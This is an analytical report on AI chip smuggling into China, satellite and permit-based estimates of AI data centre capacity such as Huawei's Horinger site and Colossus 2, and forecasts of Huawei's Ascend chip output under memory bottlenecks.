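Grunewald and Fist's estimates show how much these models depend on press coverage. In October 2023, before the main investigations appeared, they put a 50% chance on more than 12,500 chips reaching China in 2024 if there was a concerted smuggling effort. In June 2025, they published a median estimate for 2024 that was eleven times as high.

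### Checking against trade records

Customs data offers a more independent check. Mirror statistics compare what one country reports exporting with what its partner reports importing. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce such a gap, because exporters breaking American rules have reason to disguise the goods in Malaysia, while importers have less reason to do so in China.

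If the missing $3.2 billion consisted entirely of AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100e, or 27% of Epoch AI's median estimate. Adding this amount to the alleged cases could count some servers twice. Total smuggling could also be higher, because smugglers use other countries too and may disguise goods on arrival in China.

Trade gaps also have causes other than smuggling. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, while exporting countries usually don't. But this adds only a little, and Malaysia's figure would have to rise more than sixfold to match China's. For comparison, CFR's *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* puts the gap between Chinese and American records of their trade at 1.3% over 2018 to 2024, although the longer record shows a marked change.

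Indirect routes could explain more of the discrepancy. If a Malaysian factory sends ordinary servers to a Hong Kong distributor that resells them in mainland China, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. Supermicro's plant in the Malaysian state of Johor can make up to 5,000 server racks a month, and the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has assembled racks there since 2023, according to TrendForce (2025), a market research firm. Malaysian and Chinese customs may also classify the same machine differently, one as a server and the other as parts. Both could happen even if no restricted chips were shipped.

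Malaysian customs officers have, however, caught exporters disguising AI servers. In June 2026 they found 72 labelled "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. In October they seized another 30, worth about $12.2 million, and linked them to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Both shipments came from abroad and were passing through the airport's free-trade zone. The seizures make it more plausible that smuggling explains the gap, but their value is tiny compared with $3.2 billion.

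Large shipments into Malaysia are weaker evidence of smuggling. Taiwan's computer exports there reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. But Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, and about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Chips that stay in those data centres aren't smuggled, even if Chinese customers rent them.

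Researchers can also trace individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain roughly 440 chips. All Eyes on Wagner's earlier *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) found six shipments worth $642,060.

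These traces are good evidence of the routes but weak evidence of volume. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the documents, so it would have missed a shipment labelled "computer components". It considers its count almost certainly too low.

### What would narrow the range

Of the pending cases, a court finding on Megaspeed would help the estimate most. In the simplified calculation above, the total is about 430,000 H100e if none of the company's missing chips went to China and 790,000 if all of them did. The US government confirmed in November 2026 that it was criminally investigating the company, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). Earlier that year, Indonesian police raided a local subsidiary and found racks without their processors, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*,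 but this doesn't establish where the processors went.

Serial numbers could let analysts measure the detection rate instead of guessing it. *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (The Rakyat Post, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed it had delivered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. One rack isn't enough to estimate the total. But if investigators could trace 100 separate purchases, chosen at random from the chips smuggled into China, and 25 led to buyers already in the case table, the detection rate would be about 25%, with a 90% interval of 18% to 32%. With the other inputs fixed, the total would lie between about 480,000 and 850,000 H100e, compared with 255,000 to 1.5 million for detection rates of 10% to 60%.

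Such a sample is hard to obtain inside China, so Grunewald and Fist propose collecting the data elsewhere. Under their draft rule, owners who moved or sold more than 100 controlled chips abroad within three months would have to report the serial numbers. Grunewald and Fist also want chip designers to add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China. Analysts could then count chips as missing if their owners couldn't provide that proof, though not all of them would be in China.

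Analysts may soon be able to test explanations for the Malaysian gap. The US tightened its licensing rules for Southeast Asia on 19 November 2026, and Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia and three neighbouring countries, according to The Rakyat Post. If the pause lasts and China still records nearly $2 billion a year of server imports from Malaysia after existing stocks run down, most of those servers are probably ordinary machines. A sharp fall in imports would suggest that many of the servers contained restricted chips.

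## What can satellite images and permits reveal about AI data centres?

Analysts often lose track of chips at a border, but thousands of chips in one place produce visible signs that anyone can photograph. The largest AI data centres need as much electricity as a city, and nearly all of it turns into heat that has to leave the building. The cooling equipment usually stands outdoors or on the roof. Analysts use its size to estimate the site's IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. They then use the IT power to estimate how many chips are inside.

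Epoch AI maintains a public database of such estimates, which launched with 13 American sites. Those sites had about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By late November 2026, the database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

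### What is visible from above

From orbit, a data hall is a large building with a flat, pale roof, and so is a warehouse. Analysts tell them apart by three kinds of equipment around the hall:

- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top. Cooling towers have a few large fans, and air-cooled chillers have many small ones.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, are plain boxes in neat rows along the building, without fans.
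- A substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a grey slab with transformers and cables. In China and in hot countries it is often indoors.

An image's sharpness determines which of these an analyst can use. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images in which each pixel covers 10 metres of ground, which is sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Identifying the equipment requires pixels of 50 cm or less, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 cm. Recent images that sharp cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so analysts have few of them. Epoch AI's record of Colossus 2, one of the world's largest AI data centres, uses five such images.

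Permits can provide some of the missing information. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and the application gives the number and capacity of the generators. It may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. But some companies install much less backup power than the site uses at its peak, and plans change after the company files them. Many countries don't publish these documents.

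### From fans to chips

Epoch AI converts cooling equipment into computing power in four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove. Epoch AI fitted this relationship to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
2. Divide by a "cooling overhead", because some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies. The result is the IT power.
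3. Divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips.
4. Multiply by the chip's H100e value.

The first step can be checked against a permit for Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers there, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat. The permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to 211.7 MW by standard conversions.

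Most estimates are less exact. Where Epoch AI could check its cooling model against another figure, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data, so its errors may be larger at new sites. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW for one building. Its current estimate for that building is 369 MW. Some Amazon data centres have no obvious external cooling, so the model doesn't work for them.

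### Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

1. Only part of the campus runs AI. Epoch AI leaves out the north zone, which lacks the necessary cooling.
2. Three AI buildings were operating by August 2026. Their fans left coloured traces in the images, because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. In March Epoch AI had counted only one building. A second had its cooling towers, but no vapour was rising from them and a crane still stood over the roof.
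3. The cooling equipment could support 286 MW in those three buildings and a fourth that had not yet opened, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of Epoch AI's research. The substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW) suggest a similar size.
4. The racks are about 76% full. Multiplying 286 MW by 0.76 gives 217 MW, which matches Epoch AI's projection of 216 MW for the four buildings. The three already open account for 170 MW.
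5. The chips are about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch AI inferred this mix from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. It works out at about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of other equipment.
6. Each 910C is worth 0.76 H100e. The 910Cs therefore supply about 80,000 H100e, nearly the whole total.

The fourth assumption is the weakest, because 76% is the reported occupancy of the whole Horinger New Area, the district around the campus. If Huawei's own racks were full, the three buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e. Epoch AI's usual error of up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the IT power between 121 and 238 MW, or 58,000 to 113,000 H100e with the same mix of chips.

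Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 351 MW and 141,000 H100e by early 2028. The fourth building would add 46 MW and 23,000 H100e in December 2026. Another building, under construction in August 2026, can reportedly hold 100,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that these will be Ascend 950s, worth about 0.505 H100e each, and again that the racks will be 76% full. That gives about 38,000 H100e (100,000 × 0.76 × 0.505), close to the projected 37,000. The site's electrical power would double but its computing power would grow by only 74%, because the newer chips have a lower H100e value and Epoch AI allows more power for each one.

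### The comparison with Colossus 2

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's company xAI. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed it at 946 MW of IT power and ranked it second in the world. By late November, Epoch AI had raised the figure to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, which put it first. Epoch AI's often-repeated finding that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing power uses the older figure, and the share is 5.5% with the newer one.

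Horinger has a larger share of the power, about 14%. It gets about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2, so electricity alone is a poor guide to how the two sites compare.

The estimates for Colossus 2 are also more reliable, because SpaceX disclosed chip numbers and power in a filing for investors. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the first cluster had about 110,000 Nvidia chips and 210 MW of what the filing calls "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean power for the servers and multiplies it by 1.14 to include other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power. The same method gives 946 MW by June 2026. Images of the cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW, and the gas turbines could support about 900 MW. These three estimates are close enough that SpaceXAI had probably completed the expansion it described.

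### When images contradict announcements

The Federation of American Scientists used two sites to test what images can add to company statements. A trained imagery analyst compared public images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. The analyst also identified the equipment at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis and compared it with permits and statements from the local electricity utility.

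Khazna's first announcement was accurate. It said on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 it said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August. Unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures", which is possible, it announced their completion about four months early.

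The opening date was even less reliable. In October 2024 Khazna planned to have the site operating by the third quarter of 2025. Six months later it said the first phase would open in December 2026. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so an analyst could have doubted the first date even without satellite images.

In Memphis, images conflicted with permits. The authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October shows 12 turbines.

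The study also used images to estimate power capacity at Memphis. The utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation, and a third substation looked about the same size, so the author inferred that it could also supply 150 MW. This matched the utility's plans, but the method depended on having a published capacity for a similar substation. The study then compared Epoch AI's range for the site, about 200 to 500 MW, with a published capacity of 300 MW. This is a loose test, and the author had also worked on Epoch AI's database.

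### When will new capacity open?

Construction follows a regular order, so the stage a building has reached helps analysts forecast when it will open. The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages as site clearing, layout of the halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of power and cooling, and final testing. Analysts measure how long earlier buildings took to open after reaching a given stage, then add that time to the date when a new building reaches it.

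Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* applies this to a large campus in Indiana. Foundations for buildings 19 to 32 were visible in May 2026. The first 16 buildings took 22 months to open from a similar stage, so Epoch AI expects the new ones to open in March 2028. For shorter-term forecasts, it assumes a building opens five months after its roof is finished.

That rule was too optimistic for buildings 17 and 18. Epoch AI assumed that their roofs would be complete in late January 2026, and in June it still expected the buildings to open that month. An image from 3 June showed unfinished generators and cooling equipment, so Epoch AI added four months and moved the opening date to 19 October.

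A broader check is possible because in November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of total power, including cooling and losses. Its later records mostly give IT power, which it multiplies by 1.2 to 1.4 to get total power. On that basis, the results are:

| Site | Forecast | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 23 March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | between 6 April and 15 June 2026 |
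| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | not reached |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | not reached by late November 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | July 2026 | between late May and early November 2026 |

Abilene has 824 MW of IT power, so its total power exceeds 1 GW if the multiplier is above about 1.21. This is likely because the site uses air cooling, which tends to raise the multiplier. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists the Atlanta site at 636 MW of IT power, or at most about 890 MW in total, and projects no further growth. At least four of the five forecasts were therefore too early. Epoch AI's forecast of Colossus 2's eventual size was much more accurate. It expected the site to reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and the site had 1.475 million by late November.

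Some of the later dates are also estimates. Epoch AI chose 23 March as the opening date for New Carlisle's buildings 12 to 16 based on how long earlier buildings had taken, not on an announcement, so the comparison is partly between two of its own estimates.

Microsoft's site in Wisconsin provides a clearer test of forecasting, because the company announced when the first building started operating. Epoch AI had forecast March 2026, and the building started operating on 16 April, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. A longer-range forecast was less accurate. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027. Microsoft then redesigned the campus, and Epoch AI now expects only two buildings by that date, with 737 MW of IT power, and the full site in May 2028.

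An announcement that a data centre has opened can be ambiguous. In June 2026 Microsoft announced that Fairwater in Wisconsin was "fully operational ahead of schedule", according to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026), but Epoch AI counted one working building out of a planned eleven. Microsoft was probably referring only to the first phase, so anyone writing a forecast question about the site would have to specify which buildings count.

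Delays appear to be common elsewhere too. The satellite analysis company SynMax found signs of possible delay at about 40% of the American sites it examined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies deny that they are behind schedule, but SynMax's finding and the results above give forecasters good reason to add a few months to most announced dates.

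### What the images leave out

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the images can't show chips inside a building, but replies that they still let outsiders verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity.

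The computing power of a data centre like Horinger depends heavily on the type of chip it uses. If Horinger's 170 MW powered Nvidia chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the site would have about 200,000 H100e, two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate. The buildings could look the same from above. Epoch AI uses sales and ownership data to rule out the Nvidia chips, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on how well it knows who owns which chips. The estimate would be too low if such chips had been smuggled to the site on a large scale.

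Power use is also uncertain. Epoch AI says that a data centre's average power draw is typically 60% to 80% of its capacity. Vapour and spinning fans show that a building is running but not how much power it is using. Thermal images may help, and a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

The purpose of the work inside is even harder to observe. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that in May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all the computing power at the first Colossus site. The contract transferred control of about 276,000 H100e without requiring any change to the building. Outside observers also cannot tell whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

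Heim and Pilz are therefore right that images alone can't measure computing power. But Epoch AI also uses other evidence, and its estimates are good enough for many questions. For example, an error of a factor of 1.4 hardly matters when one site has 18 times the computing power of another.

### Could a state keep a very large AI project unseen?

A single 1 GW site would be very hard to hide. At the sites Epoch AI had tracked by November 2025, construction took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach that size, so satellites have many chances to photograph it. The cooling equipment is also hard to conceal. China publishes less information than the United States, but a local government announcement helped Epoch AI date the fourth building at Horinger.

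Finding an unknown site is harder than watching a known one. Epoch AI usually learns of sites from news reports, company announcements or other databases, and the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres from images alone. Sites below about 100 MW are harder to find, and together they could hold a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's database probably omits more than half of the world's AI computing power, although much of that is missing because Epoch AI focuses on large, recent and mostly American sites. Intelligence services can search more widely, but outsiders don't know how well their searches work.

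A state that wants to deter a rival also has to know what the rival is doing inside its data centres. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The threat only works if those rivals can recognise such a bid in time.

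AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that rivals can track each other's progress towards superintelligence. Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, because better algorithms can achieve more with less computing power, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. A breakthrough may come faster than rivals can detect it. The work may be spread over many laboratories and sites. And the spying needed to follow it could cause a conflict, since the same information would help a rival catch up.

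A state that misjudged the evidence might miss a dangerous project, or attack a data centre that only served ordinary customers. Suppose that a rival has 20 large sites and one of them houses a dangerous project. If observers have a 90% chance of flagging that site and a 10% chance of flagging each ordinary one, they will on average flag 0.9 dangerous sites and 1.9 ordinary ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged sites would be harmless. These numbers are invented, but no published test shows that observers can do better, and satellite images give them little help in telling dangerous sites from ordinary ones.

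The proposal acknowledges part of this problem and calls on states to develop ways to tell destabilising projects from acceptable ones. Until those exist, a government can use satellite monitoring to learn a year or more ahead that a rival will have the capacity for a very large project, but not to decide when to act.

International agreements could make better use of satellite images if they limited something visible, such as the power of individual sites. If the cap were 500 MW and estimates were off by more than a factor of 1.4 only 20% of the time, equally often too high and too low, an estimate of 700 MW would mean about a 90% chance that the site was over the cap. Estimates between 500 and 700 MW could trigger a request for an inspection. Checking limits on training AI models would require something else, such as access to the site or records of the chips and their use. The International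 Atomic Energy Agency already has a satellite imagery team for checking nuclear commitments, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends that AI agreements use images in the same way, as one source among several.

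## How many AI chips will China be able to make?

Satellite images show how much data center space China is building for AI chips, but its factories may not be able to make enough chips to fill it. The scarcest part limits how many chips they can make, so analysts look for it first.

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that China's domestic memory supply would support only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026, down from 805,000 the year before. It expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. The Ascend 910C has 128 GB of memory, or eight stacks of 16 GB, so 2 million stacks would be enough for 250,000 chips. China could have made processor dies for more than 5 million. The forecast may have been too high, because some chips fail during packaging and their memory is lost with them. At the 20% failure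 rate that Epoch AI assumes, 2 million stacks would yield 200,000 chips.

A year later, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 was 1.5 million. Memory was indeed the bottleneck, but Huawei had found ways around it.

### What did the 2025 forecasts count?

Forecasts for 2025 had differed by a factor of four:

| Source | Date | Chips in 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 | Chinese AI chips, perhaps only those with Chinese-made dies |
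| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 805,000 | Finished Ascends, with dies from TSMC or SMIC |
| CFR, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | Finished 910Cs |
| CFR, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | Finished 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 | Finished Ascends |

CFR described its high case as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published a slightly higher number three months earlier. CFR said SemiAnalysis had forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but that appears to be the forecast for 2026. So the scenario that CFR meant to be far too generous was close to the later estimates. The mistake hardly affects CFR's argument, because even the high case gave Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

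The Commerce Department's figure could be low because it excludes dies made outside China. TSMC had made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei in breach of export controls, according to SemiAnalysis. The 910C contains two dies and the older 910B contains one, so the Ascends that SemiAnalysis counted in 2024 and 2025 would have needed at most about 2.2 million dies. TSMC's dies could therefore have been enough for both years' chips.

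Confusing dies with chips causes errors in the other direction. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies each, the 910Cs would use 1.2 million dies. The other 400,000 would make 200,000 to 400,000 more chips, at one or two dies each, for a total of 800,000 to 1 million. Someone who mistook the 1.6 million dies for finished chips would think Bloomberg's figure matched Epoch AI's later estimate.

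Most later evidence supports a figure of about 800,000 for 2025. Epoch AI's number is weak confirmation, since its Huawei data combines other analysts' estimates. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites figures from the Chinese news site Guancha that put Huawei's shipments at 812,000. Huawei also said in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems. If each held the full 384 chips, they would contain at least 384,000 910Cs, which is hard to reconcile with a 2025 total of 200,000 Ascends of all kinds. The main exception is Bloomberg, whose sources implied a figure of only about 300,000 910Cs that year, less than half of SemiAnalysis' 653,000.

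### Why output did not fall in 2026

Epoch AI builds its 2026 estimate from four supplies of memory and matches each to the chip that can use it:

| Memory | Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Foreign HBM acquired by the end of 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| New HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 |
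| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Domestic HBM is enough for only 240,000 of these chips, close to what SemiAnalysis had forecast. The rest use memory that SemiAnalysis had expected to run out, considered unsuitable, or left out of its forecast because it assumed no smuggling.

Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, most of them just before American controls took effect. SemiAnalysis expected this stockpile to be gone by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI calculates that some was left:

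1. Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. By the end of 2025 it had made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Allowing for a 20% failure rate in packaging, these used 7.6 million stacks.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would support 280,000 more 910Cs after the same losses.

HBM smuggled during 2025 saved enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 chips, bringing the total to 430,000. Epoch AI infers the smuggled amount from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative.

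Lower-bandwidth memory made a bigger difference. SemiAnalysis had judged it unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei used it in the 950PR, which it designed for a stage called prefill. In this stage, the chip processes the user's whole request at once, which requires a lot of arithmetic. Slow memory does less harm here than in the next stage, decode, when the chip produces the answer token by token and constantly reads from memory. Huawei kept the scarce HBM for the 950DT.

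Huawei calls the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, a type of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper type that CXMT could already make in large volumes. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and the memory modules in a photograph said to show the chip are too far from the processor to be HBM.

Huawei also shrank the processor's dies. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and the 950 has two of about 400 mm² each. At the defect rate in the earlier yield example (70% good dies at 137 mm²), the share of good dies would rise from 18% to 35%. A wafer also holds about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so it would yield more than three times as many good ones.

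A bottleneck calculation therefore gives an upper limit only for a particular chip design, and it must include any stockpile. Huawei published the roadmap that included the 950PR on 18 September 2025, ten days after SemiAnalysis' article. New chips take a year or more to design, so the workaround was already well under way when the article came out. Analysts who find a bottleneck should also estimate how much a redesign would reduce performance, and revise their forecast when a roadmap shows that a company has accepted that reduction.

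### How solid is the estimate of 1.5 million?

The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. This total matches Epoch AI's estimate less well than it appears to, because the Journal included about 750,000 chips from the whole 950 family, while Epoch AI counts 750,000 of the 950PR alone and another 320,000 950DTs. Epoch AI also took its 950PR figure from Huawei's reported production target rather than calculating it from memory supply.

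The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM are the most doubtful part. On 25 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT had sent samples of HBM3E, a recent generation, to chip designers, but only 20% to 30% of the HBM3E it made worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. If these 950DTs were delayed until 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to 1.26 million chips, or about 760,000 H100e.

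A rough check against Huawei's expected revenue supports an output of more than a million chips, but not the 950DTs. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on orders already received, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. At the start of the year, a 950PR card cost roughly 60,000 yuan and a 910C board about 90,000, according to Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. At those prices, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in 84 billion yuan, or about $12.4 billion, which already accounts for all the expected revenue. Another 320,000 950DTs would add nearly $12 billion at the September price of 250,000 yuan. Perhaps customers had not yet ordered them, or large buyers pay much less than the quoted prices.

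Prices can also indicate whether memory is still scarce. The 950DT's quoted price rose by 20% to 50% in the two months to September, which Mint attributes to the cost of HBM. A sustained fall in the price while demand stayed high would suggest that the memory bottleneck was easing.

### Computing power with Chinese memory alone

Huawei's 880,000 H100e in 2026 would be under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI chips by computing power, so China as a whole would make about 1.1 million H100e.

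By 2028 Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's if it used only Chinese HBM. This doesn't mean that its share falls from 4% to 1% on the same basis, because the 2026 figure includes foreign HBM and lower-bandwidth memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make 121,000 H100e in 2026, about 0.5% of Nvidia's output, so the comparable share doubles by 2028. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's lead into two parts, which multiply to give the total:

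| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |

The memory gap narrows because CXMT is expanding quickly. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT devotes 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so chips completed in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If production grew steadily from zero in August 2025, CXMT started an average of about 8,000 wafers a month in that period. Using the year-end figure of 30,000 instead would overestimate output almost fourfold. The same calculation gives about 60,000 wafers a month for chips completed in 2028.

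Huawei will get less computing power from each gigabyte of memory, however. Its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, is twice as fast at arithmetic as the 950DT but has 288 GB of memory, three times the 96 GB that Epoch AI assumes for 950DTs made in 2026. Nvidia will get more computing power from each gigabyte, because its next chips are much faster at arithmetic and it may cut the memory in each one to cope with the shortage.

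### What would overturn this forecast?

More smuggled HBM would raise Huawei's output but would not bring it close to Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, it would make about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers smuggling on this scale implausible, since the memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per GB. The actual cost would probably be much higher, because grey-market HBM already costs several times what buyers outside China pay.

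A change in American policy could matter sooner. Chinese negotiators have asked Washington to relax its HBM controls. SemiAnalysis thought China could make 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei had enough memory. Those chips would have provided about 3.9 million H100e of computing power, or 17% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei could also keep using lower-bandwidth memory. Its roadmap, updated in September 2026, includes the Ascend 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027. The chip has 192 GB of memory with 2.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. That is 12.5 GB per second for each gigabyte, the same ratio as the 950PR and well below the 960DT's 33. Huawei therefore probably intends to use a similar kind of memory again, although Epoch AI sees no sign of this in the specifications for later chips.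 A million 960PRs in 2028 would add about 1 million H100e, doubling the output that Epoch AI expects from Chinese HBM alone.

Chinese HBM production could also improve faster than expected. Huawei has designed its own version with a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as in HBM4, the newest industry standard. It will present the design at a conference in 2027, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), a Russian news report. But the design requires bonding five whole wafers together before cutting them, so manufacturers can't discard bad memory dies first. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of the stacks would work (0.9 to the fifth power), even with perfect bonding.

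Epoch AI tested an optimistic case for 2030 in which China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). That would be 18 times the HBM capacity Epoch AI expects China to have at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make chips equivalent to 12 million to 18 million H100s a year, only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

### The case for more optimism

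Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind American ones, according to 聯合新聞網. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Liang agrees that production capacity will hold China back until 2028, but expects the problem to ease considerably in about five years. He blames a shortage of advanced processor manufacturing, not memory. If he is right, SMIC's expansion is a better indicator of China's AI chip production than the expansion of CXMT, which makes memory. SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines but aims to raise its 7 nm and 5 nm production to 100,000 wafers a month, five times the earlier level, within two years. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. Processor dies should therefore be the limit only if SMIC's yields are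 much worse than expected or other products take most of its capacity.

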